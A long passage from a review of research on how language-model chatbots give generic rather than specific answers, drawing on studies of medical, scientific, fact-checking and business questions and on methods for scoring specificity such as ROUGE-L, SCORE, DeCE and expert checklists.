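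General advice can fail for rare diseases because the disease is an exception. At a 2024 meeting of a European network for rare kidney diseases, 42 professionals and 12 patient advocates each chose a disease, put a set of questions about it to ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. Van Eerde, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Risks and benefits of ChatGPT in informing patients and families*. The median score for correctness was 4 when ChatGPT explained the disease and 4.5 when it advised on genetic testing, and the median for helpfulness was 4 in both cases. Median helpfulness fell to 3 for questions about where to find a second opinion near a particular city or which other sources to trust. Participants complained that ChatGPT named American organisations and omitted European ones, including their own network.

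One participant wrote "Very generic answer", and several others thought the answers too general or partly irrelevant to the disease. The researchers received comments from 36 of the 54 participants but did not count how many made this complaint. They found no answer that was entirely wrong or immediately dangerous. But one expert objected to ChatGPT's advice on nephrogenic diabetes insipidus, a disorder in which the kidneys cannot hold back water. ChatGPT advised seeking medical attention at signs of dehydration such as a dry mouth or sunken eyes. The expert called this "potentially harmful" because these patients need help earlier, though the advice may be sensible for most people.

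### Suggestions before questions

The caregivers and smokers had supplied the details that the chatbots overlooked. Often, though, the first message leaves out something important, and a professional would ask about it. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) examined how often therapists and chatbots asked. They wrote two scripted conversations, one about a conflict between a partner and parents and one about depression that led to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists responded to the scripts, as did seven chatbots in May 2024.

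| Average per participant or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

The therapists also commented on the replies of three of the chatbots. One therapist disliked ChatGPT's advice to do relaxing activities and eat properly, saying, "It's just so generic." Another said of its suggestions for the family conflict that "it's not a one size fits all" and wondered what the client would do if none of them worked. A third pointed out that Replika's advice to reason with the parents could fail in a family where nobody argues with the father. None of the chatbots had asked enough about the family's culture to find out whether this was such a family.

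These chatbots gave plenty of recommendations, so their fault differs from that of the heart-failure answers. Therapists also want clients to reach their own conclusions, which gives them a reason to hold back that a doctor answering a question about chest pain doesn't have. The scripts may even have favoured the chatbots, because the client's next message was the same whatever anyone asked, so a good question brought no new information.

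The therapists praised the chatbots for validating the client's feelings and showing empathy, but the chatbots were directive about the family conflict, where the therapists wanted questions. The therapists were much more critical of the replies to suicidal thoughts, an emergency in which therapists become directive and ask about plans and means. The chatbots were too hesitant here, as only three of the seven gave a specific number to call, and two of those did so two messages after the client had mentioned suicide.

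### The BMJ Open audit

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in which experts rated half of 250 chatbot answers as problematic. The answers date from February 2025, so the models were already old when the audit appeared. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2.

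Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's press release, an answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm. Raters assessed accuracy and completeness, and checked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that two experts rated each topic. The experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

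Open questions drew worse answers than closed ones. A closed question, such as whether 5G causes cancer, often had one correct answer, while an open one, such as which supplements are best for overall health, usually required a list. Open questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, but only 51 of the 126 that were not problematic. One likely reason is that a list contains more statements that can be wrong, and each item needs its own explanation of whom it suits. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5* (2026) tested both models on guidelines for spinal fractures and found a similar gap in the newer model, ChatGPT-5, whose average accuracy was 4.36 on closed questions and 3.74 on open ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly differed, at 3.98 and 3.89.

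Some faults counted in the audit are errors, such as invented references and claims that contradict the evidence. Others are omissions of context, such as an incomplete answer or a confident one without caveats. False balance can be either, because every sentence may be true while the answer leaves out that one side has far better evidence. The published rating combines all of these, so the 49.6% figure doesn't show how many answers were wrong and how many were only incomplete. The sample questions don't describe a particular patient, so the audit provides little evidence on whether a chatbot would adapt its advice to one.

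Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Problematic answers seem to be less common when the questions are ordinary. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots answered patients' requests for advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

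The audit's reference lists had a median completeness of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. In the rosacea study, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, similar to the hypospadias study, where answers mentioned guidelines without details.

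### Newer models

Experts now often give chatbots nearly full marks on common patient questions. In *Clinical Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.3 Responses to Patient-Oriented Questions on Scoliosis* (2026), every answer passed the experts' threshold, and the overall index of expert approval was close to 0.99. An earlier study of GPT-4 reported 0.68, but it used different questions, experts and scoring. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), experts rated answers about recovery from spinal surgery without knowing which model wrote them. Average completeness scores ranged from 3.60 for Gemini to 3.81 for Claude, and the highest score given was 4.

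Results still vary by product. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) found an inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of 44 answers about a wrist injury, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave no such answers. None of the 44 answers contained potentially harmful advice. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) classed 28 of 300 answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes as unsafe or potentially unsafe, including six as seriously unsafe.

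A general answer is often the right reply to a common question, so these high scores do not show that the models can advise a particular patient. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (2026) notes that a vigorous exercise plan benefits most people but could endanger someone with certain heart conditions. Few studies test whether models tailor their advice to the patient. A scoping review of diabetes education, *Evaluation of large language model–generated information in diabetes health patient education* (2026), found only one study that measured personalisation. According to *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* (2026), most systems personalise by retrieving relevant text, and few use a patient's preferences or long-term history.

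*CDTD-Agent* (2026) is one of the few studies that score how closely advice follows the evidence separately from how well it fits the patient. Experts rated a specialised diabetes system, several general models and two doctors on both. The specialised system averaged 4.23 for personalisation, 0.63 more than GPT-4o and 0.50 more than one of the doctors. Its personalisation score was not detectably higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's, but it scored 0.80 higher for following the evidence. A model can therefore do well on one quality and worse on the other. However, the study used a single patient case, which is too little to rank the systems or to conclude that they personalise better than doctors.

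In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors rated answers to questions from health professionals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored above 90% for awareness of context, but neither did for completeness. Professionals probably know which details to include in a question, so patients' vaguer questions could be a harder test.

*Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (2026) compared a specialised chatbot and a general one, Doubao, with ordinary printed educational materials for office workers. The printed materials were comparable to the chatbots in accuracy and safety but much less useful and complete. The specialised chatbot was safer than Doubao on questions about symptoms and special groups of people.

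The evidence from 2026 indicates that models have clearly improved at providing general medical information. Too few comparable tests exist to measure how much their advice to individuals has improved, and even the newest models in these studies have successors.

### When sending the patient to a doctor is right

Nastasi and colleagues coded advice to see a clinician as no recommendation, but this advice is sometimes the best recommendation available. The four family medicine specialists in *Generative AI Chatbot for Diabetes Management*, by Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), took this view. They read conversations in which 24 Korean patients asked 643 questions of a chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4. The chatbot drew on vetted sources about diabetes and left diagnoses and prescriptions to clinicians.

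The specialists approved when the chatbot referred patients to their doctor about changes in treatment. One patient, for instance, had used an insulin pump for six years and wanted to know whether to switch to medication. No chatbot can answer that question safely without the patient's records and perhaps new tests. Some patients agreed that a physician should make decisions about medication.

The same specialists criticised the chatbot's general advice for overlooking relevant details. It often encouraged a high-protein diet, although people with kidney disease have to limit protein. One specialist worried that it would tell an elderly patient that an average blood sugar level of 6.5 is normal, without considering age. At other times it said too much. When a patient asked about corn silk water, a folk remedy, a specialist said the chatbot "could have simply said 'No'" instead of bringing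 up smoking and hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar).

These examples differ in what the chatbot would have needed to know. General knowledge settles the question about corn silk water, so a referral would only delay the answer. The pump question depends on records and a clinical judgement that the chatbot does not have. The advice on protein depends on one fact about the patient, which the chatbot could have asked for or at least mentioned. Two invented replies to a person with diabetes who asks whether to eat more protein show the difference:

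| Invented reply | What the patient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Protein needs vary from person to person, so please speak to your doctor. | Make an appointment, without knowing what to ask |
| That depends on your kidneys. Doctors often recommend more protein for people with diabetes, but people with kidney disease have to limit it. Ask for your latest kidney results before you change your diet. | Leave the diet as it is for now and ask about a particular result |

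Both replies refer the patient to a doctor, and neither says how much protein to eat. The second reply's caution is justified because it names the missing fact, explains why it matters and tells the patient what to do in the meantime. The first would fit almost any question about food. A chatbot could also ask whether the patient has kidney disease. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with checklists written by physicians, gives models points for seeking such details.

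A good referral should also say how urgent it is. In the kidney survey, participants liked the frequent advice to consult a healthcare provider, but the expert on diabetes insipidus objected that one such warning came too late. *Evaluating COPD care assistance* (2026) tested older chatbots on a chronic lung disease and found that their answers were mostly accurate but gave few steps patients could carry out, omitting, for example, when to seek urgent care. The study suggests that answers written to be safe may avoid specific instructions, but telling patients when to seek urgent care would protect them.

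Many referrals are just a standard way to end an answer. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (2026) reports that chatbots often closed by directing users to a healthcare provider or an official body for confirmation or further reading. Such a referral does no harm after a complete answer, but it is not a substitute for one.

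Some patients who need a referral do not get a clear one. In *How Accurate Is AI?* (2025), at least one reviewer flagged 14% of the answers about kidney tumours found by chance. Common reasons were incomplete information about risk, missing guidance on diagnosis and too much reassurance. One example was the statement that "most kidney masses are harmless", without enough emphasis on follow-up. Even if that is true, a patient who takes it as an all-clear may skip the scan that would show whether their own mass is harmless.

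## General statements in place of specifics in science, fact-checking and business

Scientists and executives often ask for something exact, such as which gas to use or which market to enter, and a broad answer is of little use to them even if it is true. In the first half of 2023, Peskoff and Stewart (2023), in *Credible Without Credit*, collected 100 questions from ten experts in fields from toxicology to ballroom dance, and put them to ChatGPT and YouChat, an early search chatbot. The experts rated the answers from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.5 for coherence and 4.2 for conciseness. Sourcing was poor, with only 11 of ChatGPT's answers and 19 of YouChat's scoring above the lowest mark. Accuracy was uneven, and one expert gave 4 out of 5 to an answer that was "basic but generally correct".

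The experts had no separate score for specificity, so this complaint appears only in their comments. Later studies in science, fact-checking and business do record it, under several different labels.

### Scientists' questions about their own papers

Scientists can tell when an answer leaves out the main point of a paper they wrote. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, therefore asked scientists to judge answers about their own papers. The system retrieved sentences from the papers and passed them to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model far weaker than today's leading ones. The results are therefore more useful for identifying types of error than for estimating how often current models make them.

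Two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers and commented on every answer. They and a model developer then labelled the comments, producing 49 codes. The scientists alone used 15 of these codes, including "Vague/lacks specificity". The whole team grouped the codes into seven categories.

| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The answer gives the wrong range for the differences between two sets of test results |
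| Hallucination | The answer expands "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" |
| Incomplete answer | The answer names four microphone tests but omits the calibration settings |
| Question interpretation | The question is how a type of lens-like device is made, and the answer describes its properties and uses |
| Synthesis issues | The question is how a topic developed, and the answer discusses each paper separately |
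| Formatting issues | The answer refers to points A and B without defining them |
| System failures | The answer states that the papers do not describe the microphone design, which is what the paper is about |

To test the schema, ten more scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center each asked 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first criticised the answers freely, then worked through a list of questions based on the schema. All seven categories came up again in the free comments. The final schema has 20 error patterns.

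None of the 20 categories is called generic or vague, and answers of this kind fall into at least three of them. When the scientists asked the model to compare older and newer studies, it offered generic contrasts and missed the paper's central methodological advance. The researchers coded this answer as completely incorrect because it misdescribed what had changed. Each contrast could have been true, but a list of minor contrasts can still give a false account, because a reader who asks what changed will assume that the answer lists the important changes.

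The researchers labelled a very similar fault differently in another case. One scientist asked about the main limitations of a method for modelling large numbers of satellites. The system's answer covered complexity and computing requirements, but not the exponential growth in the number of satellite combinations, which drives those requirements. The researchers coded the answer as incomplete and missing the main point.

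The device in the table's fourth example is a diffractive optic, which bends light with fine surface patterns. The scientist who asked how to make one said of the reply, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." This is a generic answer in the sense used for the VPN question, and it falls under question redirection in the schema. Another scientist asked whether methods from some papers could solve problems in the others. The system replied that each method could help with problems that needed such a method. The scientist called this "very generic" and would have preferred "I don't know". The researchers classified the reply as superfluous content, a type of incorrect answer.

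An answer with several faults can receive several codes. For example, a generic comparison of two papers that also credits a finding to the wrong paper is both incomplete and incorrect. A single label would record only one of these faults. Correcting the citation requires checking the source, while filling in the missing content requires a more detailed prompt or better retrieval. The drawback is that the number of codes does not equal the number of answers, so Martin-Boyle and colleagues cannot say what share of the answers were generic.

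Without prompting, eight of the ten scientists pointed out a missing main point, and eight pointed out missing details. Only one noticed a redirected question unprompted, and two did so with the list. Redirection may have been rare, but it may also be hard to notice because, as the researchers warn, such answers look substantive and relevant. Some scientists asked for full technical detail, which others found verbose.

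### Specificity scores in atomic layer deposition

Atomic layer deposition grows very thin films, for example in microelectronics. A machine exposes a surface to two gases in turn, and each gas reacts only until it has used up the available sites on the surface, so each cycle adds a set amount of material. The result depends on the pair of gases, the temperature and the timing, so a general description of the method does not give enough detail to grow a particular film.

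Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis*, wrote 70 questions about the technique, ranging from early graduate level to questions only a few experts could answer. GPT-4o answered each question once, without web search. Seven experts wrote 236 reviews, with ratings from 1 to 5 on four criteria. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as below average.

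| Criterion | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Average | Questions with a below-average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Very low quality | Excellent | 3.7 | 25 (36%) |
| Specificity | Too broad | Targeted | 3.6 | 29 (41%) |
| Relevance | Irrelevant fluff | Relevant answer | 3.7 | 28 (40%) |
| Accuracy | All made up | All correct | 3.9 | 18 (26%) |

For 29 questions, at least one expert found the answer too broad, but only 18 answers got a low mark for accuracy. Relevance has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere and includes whether the model picked the most useful example, such as the most common process for a material, so a generic answer could lose marks for relevance as well as specificity.

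The experts also rated how difficult each question was and how specific an answer it required. The two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), since an easy question can require an exact number. To test whether answers were worse on questions that were harder or required more specific answers, the researchers divided all ratings into high (4 or 5) and the rest, then calculated p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if the two ratings were unrelated.

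| Rating of the answer | Link with difficulty (p) | Link with narrowness (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.033 | 0.339 |
| Specificity | 0.778 | 0.280 |
| Relevance | 0.016 | 0.342 |
| Accuracy | 0.350 | 0.007 |

Harder questions got answers of lower quality and relevance, and narrower questions got less accurate answers, but specificity did not fall detectably in either case. *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025), a news item from the American Institute of Physics, reports that the model struggled with "more difficult and specific questions", which is true only of the quality, relevance and accuracy scores.

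Even the three links with p-values below 0.05 are weak evidence. With eight independent tests, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and none of the eight is that low. The tests also treat several reviews of the same answer as independent, which probably makes the links look more certain than they are.

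Raters may have marked some vague answers down for accuracy rather than specificity. When asked for exact figures, such as how much a zinc oxide film grows per cycle, GPT-4o sometimes gave a range. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues considered these replies correct but less precise than an expert would expect, and linked them to the lower accuracy ratings for narrow questions. If the raters did mark wide ranges as inaccurate, the specificity scores understate how vague the answers were.

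Nearly all the answers that described a process also listed possible first gases and possible second gases as if any pair would work. Each gas might suit some process, but a researcher would not know which two to combine. In other cases, the model named specific gases that were probably wrong. For magnesium fluoride films, it suggested two fluorine gases, although the researchers could find no published process that used either one. They found at least five suspected fabrications of this kind.

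A later review, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), reports a test in which a general answer cannot succeed. The model controls a deposition machine and receives a request such as ten cycles of alumina. It must work out which gases to use and select the right channels. GPT-4o scored 0.72 out of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.93 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.96. All three scored 1.0 when the request named the gases, so the difference lay in choosing the process. Newer models choose better when they have to, but the test does not show that they commit to one process when a researcher asks an open question and a list would also pass as an answer.

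### General reasons for a fact-checking verdict

A fact-check can give a firm verdict but only generic reasons for it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CANDY* by having eleven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each explain their verdicts on 2,000 Chinese news claims and rumours. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with evidence from official and rumour-checking websites, found 4,891 flawed, and gave each of those a single label.

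Two of the seven labels describe reasons that do not settle the claim. "Overgeneralized reasoning" is speculation from broad or superficial grounds. In the study's example, a model accepts the claim that a new technology makes batteries last ten times as long, on the grounds that the technology sector has advanced rapidly. The sector has advanced rapidly, but that would be true even if the battery claim were false.

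"Under informativeness" means that a model is too strict or cautious to offer anything useful. One model rejected the claim that moderate mahjong playing can prevent dementia because the World Health Organization had not announced it. The organisation has not commented on most claims, true or false, so the lack of an announcement does not show whether this one is true. A useful explanation would have described what research has found about mental activity and dementia.

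| Label | Flawed explanations | Share of all flawed | Came with a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 1,703 | 34.8% | 92% |
| Factual inconsistency | 1,340 | 27.4% | 95% |
| Overgeneralized reasoning | 716 | 14.6% | 92% |
| Under informativeness | 451 | 9.2% | 94% |
| Three kinds of inconsistency with the instructions, the claim or the answer itself | 681 | 13.9% | 79% |

Overgeneralized and under-informative explanations together make up 24% of the flawed ones and 5% of all 22,000. Both usually came with a wrong verdict, but a general reason can also lead to a right one. A model that rejects every dramatic battery claim because such claims are often exaggerated will usually be correct. At the study's average accuracy of roughly 70%, about 15,000 verdicts would have been correct, yet the annotators marked only 428 explanations with correct verdicts as flawed. The models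 may have seldom given flawed explanations when their verdicts were right, or the annotators may have read less strictly once they saw a correct verdict.

The single label also hides some generic wording. In about 30% of replies about breaking news, the models used stock sentences that would fit almost any event, saying for example that official institutions had emphasised the incident and that major broadcasters had covered it. These sentences count as fabrication when no such coverage existed, so the 24% excludes them.

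Guo and colleagues attribute more than 85% of the errors in the two categories to poor judgement of risk. The models often failed to recognise dangerous claims, such as financial scams, but hedged on harmless everyday advice. The annotators were ten master's students in computer science, and their agreement was good (kappa = 0.76). They could compare an explanation with the collected evidence, but they may have been less able to tell whether a reason was too general for a medical claim.

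### Executive decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Sovrano AI, tested whether six leading models could give managers what they need: a decision and a plan for carrying it out. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions from their experience in finance, marketing, business and product management in Europe, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 points.

Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for domain knowledge, fit with the local market, reasoning, communication and actionability. An actionable answer contains a realistic plan, with steps in a workable order and specific values, dates and tools. For a company planning job cuts in Germany, "engage stakeholders early" would score badly for actionability, while an instruction to consult the works council in March, before sending any notices,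 would score better.

The main result is the solve rate. An answer solves the question if its average mark is at least 3.0 and it meets at least 60% of the checklist, with partly met points counting as half. On an eight-point checklist, an answer with four full points and two partial ones scores 5/8, or 62.5%, and meets the checklist requirement. With only one partial point, it scores 56% and fails.

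The professionals also wrote ideal answers to 33 of the questions, and other experts graded these alongside the models' answers.

| Answers by | Solve rate, all 413 questions | Solve rate, 33 questions | Checklist, 33 questions | Average mark, 33 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Not tested | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 |
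| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 |

The paper's main table lists the human experts' result beside the models' scores on all 413 questions, and the gap there between the experts and Fable 5 is 36 percentage points. On the 33 questions that both answered, the gap is 53 points.

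However, the people who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew which points would count. Their lead over Fable 5 was 40 points on the checklist but only 0.29 on the five general criteria. An equally good expert who had not seen the checklist would probably have scored below 92.4%. Graders ranked the human answers first in 74% of cases and Fable 5's first in 9%. The human experts therefore seem to have been better, but the solve rate overstates their lead.

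The professionals also had to make the questions hard, rewriting each one until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the question's checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts. The six models then had to reach 60% to pass. Their solve rates on ordinary management questions could be much higher.

Arnal and colleagues did not analyse why answers failed, so the number of generic ones is unknown. The actionability marks do not help much in estimating it, because graders tended to give higher actionability marks to answers they marked higher on the other four criteria. The correlation between actionability and the average of the other four marks was 0.82, the highest for any criterion.

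The one fully graded example scored poorly even though it wasn't generic. The head of a German grocery chain wanted a one-page memo on whether to expand into Italy. The model recommended investing in the German stores and running a small Italian trial, and it used figures from the question to reject the two alternatives. One expert grader gave it 2 of the 8 checklist points and the other gave it 1.5. For example, the checklist required a breakdown of spending over the five years, but the memo said only that a detailed spending plan would follow within 60 days. One grader gave the memo 5 for actionability and the other gave it 2. Such disagreement was common across the study, where the two graders' average marks for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, compared with 0.52 for their checklist scores.

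### The labels compared

The table matches each study's labels to generic, partial and false as closely as possible. In the scholarly schema, "partially incorrect" means that an answer mixes right and wrong statements, not that it is correct but incomplete. *EuroExec* uses "partial" to describe how well an answer meets a single checklist point, rather than the whole answer.

A low score for specificity or actionability can mean that an answer is generic or only that it lacks details, so those scores appear in two columns. Generic answers can also be listed under "false", as in the comparison of older and newer studies. Prakash and colleagues likewise counted security tips that did not fit the threat as inaccuracies.

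| Field and study | Generic | Partial | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about research papers, Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Question redirection, missed main point or superfluous content | Lacking details, incomplete definition and other omissions | Incorrect answer, hallucination |
| Materials science, Yanguas-Gil and colleagues | Low specificity ("too broad") or low relevance | Low specificity | Low accuracy |
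| Fact-checking, Guo and colleagues | Overgeneralized reasoning, under informativeness | No separate label | Factual fabrication, factual inconsistency |
| Business, Arnal and colleagues | Low actionability | Low actionability, or checklist points missed or partly met | Low mark for domain knowledge |

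## How specificity is scored and checked against experts

Having experts read thousands of answers takes too long. A lawyer can need about 45 minutes to check one, according to *Beyond Pointwise Scores* by Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025). Early automatic scores tend to favour generic answers. Newer methods compare an answer with a list of details or points, and their results depend heavily on what is in the list.

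### Why older scores favour generic answers

Similarity scores compare an answer with an expert's reference answer. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates how much of each text that series covers. The table compares three invented answers with the reference "A VPN does not hide your browsing history from your family."

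| Invented answer | Kind | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| A VPN does hide your browsing history from your family. | False | 0.95 |
| A VPN hides your IP address from the websites you visit. | Generic | 0.36 |
| No, because the browser stores that list on the computer itself. | Specific | 0 |

The false answer differs from the reference by one word, while the specific answer shares no words with it. The generic answer shares some because it uses the topic's vocabulary. On 100 real legal answers, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between ROUGE-L and experts' scores, which could be due to chance.

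Relevance scores have a similar weakness. In a common method, a model reads the answer, writes questions that the answer would fit, and measures how similar they are to the real question. *SCORE* used a version of this on answers by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. GPT-4o's answers were more specific, but one judge scored Gemini's clearly higher for relevance (0.83 to 0.73), while the other scored the two almost the same (0.68 to 0.69).

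Fact-checking each sentence separately discourages detail in another way. Suppose a chatbot is always right about general facts but right about details only 80% of the time. If it makes three general statements, its precision is 100%. If it adds two details, its expected precision falls to (3 + 1.6)/5, or 92%, even though the answer contains more true information. The same thing happens with citations. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), 90% of Perplexity's 31 citations were accurate, compared with 81% of Gemini's 111, but Gemini supplied about 90 accurate citations and Perplexity about 28.

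### SCORE: details that the sources confirm

A team led from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built *SCORE* for questions about natural hazards. The researchers generated 1,412 questions for 40 professions, such as dam safety inspector, and seven hazards, such as drought. The chatbots answered from five research abstracts per question. The specificity score takes four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into single claims.
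2. Three model judges check each claim for four kinds of detail: the hazard, the location, the time span and the intensity. They choose "yes" if the claim states the detail and the abstracts confirm it, "no" if the claim states it but the abstracts do not confirm it, and "n/a" if the claim does not mention it. The majority decides.
3. For each kind of detail, a program calculates the share of "yes" among the "yes" and "no" labels.
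4. It averages the four shares with weights of 0.6 for the hazard, 0.2 for the location and 0.1 each for the time span and intensity. If no claim mentions a kind of detail, the program leaves out that share and its weight.

Leaving unmentioned details out of the score makes it a weaker test for generic answers. Take the invented answer "Heat waves strain power grids." Its only detail is the hazard, which the abstracts confirm, so it scores 0.6/0.6, or 1. A second answer predicts that heat waves will strain Arizona's grid over the next 30 to 50 years. If the abstracts confirm the hazard and the state but not the period, it scores (0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/0.9, or 0.89, which is lower than the vaguer answer's score. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer states enough details, and it gives most of the weight to the hazard, which the question has often already named.

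To compare the labels with human ones, ten annotators read 50 answers, with two annotators for each.

| Detail | Annotators agree with each other | Kappa | GPT-4o agrees with annotators | Qwen3-8B agrees with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 0.67 | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 0.68 | 77% | 73% |
| Intensity | 78% | 0.46 | 75% | 59% |
| Time span | 52% | 0.26 | 45% | 40% |

The example of a period of 30 to 50 years comes from a real disagreement. The annotators gave the label "yes" because the answer mentioned a period, GPT-4o gave "n/a" because the wording was vague, and Qwen gave "no" because the abstracts did not contain that range. The annotators labelled the four kinds of detail but did not rate how specific each answer was as a whole, so their labels cannot show that a high score means a specific answer.

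A different part of *SCORE* is better suited to finding generic answers. It changes the hazard or the place in a question and measures how much the answer changes. If advice on drought in Fresno stays almost the same when the question is about ice storms in Tulsa, the advice was not specific to Fresno. Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, and *SCORE* suggests that they may have been more generic. This test needs no reference answer, but it cannot show whether the details that changed were right.

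### DeCE: criteria from an expert's answer

DeCE, short for Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation, can penalise an answer for what it leaves out because it starts from an expert's answer. Yu and colleagues, most of them at the information company Thomson Reuters, used 224 legal questions. Attorneys had written the reference answers and divided each into required information and helpful information, such as further case law. A model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produces two scores:

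precision = statements in the chatbot's answer that the reference supports / all statements in the chatbot's answer

recall = required points that the chatbot's answer covers / all required points

The judge writes its own yes-or-no questions from the required information. In the paper's example, about the expert affidavits needed for a malpractice case in Minnesota, the reference supports four of the chatbot's six statements, for a precision of 0.67. The chatbot covers three of the four required points, for a recall of 0.75. A generic answer can score well on precision, but keeping the two scores separate shows its low recall.

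When they need one number, the researchers use F2, which gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The Minnesota answer has an F2 of 0.73. To test DeCE, five models each answered 20 questions, and four legal experts scored the 100 answers. The table shows how closely several automatic scores correlated with the experts' scores.

| Automatic score | Precision | Recall | F2 |
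|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPTScore, a model judge with general criteria | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker, which compares single claims | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| One overall grade from 0 to 4 | – | – | 0.35 |

DeCE's advantage over GPTScore comes entirely from recall. A judge with general criteria was just as good at detecting unsupported statements, but worse at detecting missing content.

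The gap between 0.78 and 0.35 makes a single overall grade look worse than it is, because the 0.35 compares an overall grade with the experts' F2, which is a different kind of judgement. The experts also gave overall grades to GPT-4o's answers to the whole question set. The judge's overall grade correlated with those at 0.59, and DeCE's F2 at only 0.46. Each method agreed better with experts who had graded in the same way. The two sets of answers differed, so the four figures are not fully comparable. The 0.78 shows that a model can apply criteria much as a lawyer would, but not that the criteria capture a lawyer's whole opinion. *Thomson* (2026), a later paper by DeCE's developers, states that the method closes most of the gap between a simple model judge and human experts. That holds for experts who score precision and recall separately.

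DeCE's precision can also penalise good detail. If a chatbot cites a valid case that the attorney did not list, the judge counts it as unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of about 0.42, and some of the statements that lowered its precision may have been correct.

### Checklists from experts

Other researchers write the checklist directly. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) explain in *Prosa* that a single grade is hard to give consistently because the judge has to weigh many qualities at once. A question about one point is easier to answer consistently. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues replaced rating scales with yes-or-no questions, and average agreement among 12 judge models rose by 0.45.

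*ResearchRubrics* contains 101 requests for research reports and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, but they mean people with a strong technical background who knew the topic, not specialists in it. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Negative weights are for errors and other faults. A model judge decides whether a report satisfies each criterion (1), partly satisfies it (0.5) or does not satisfy it (0), and the score is:

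score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Between 45% and 50% of all failures came from not meeting unstated requirements or not combining information from several sources. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects even if the user doesn't ask about them. The agents did much better on explicit requirements.

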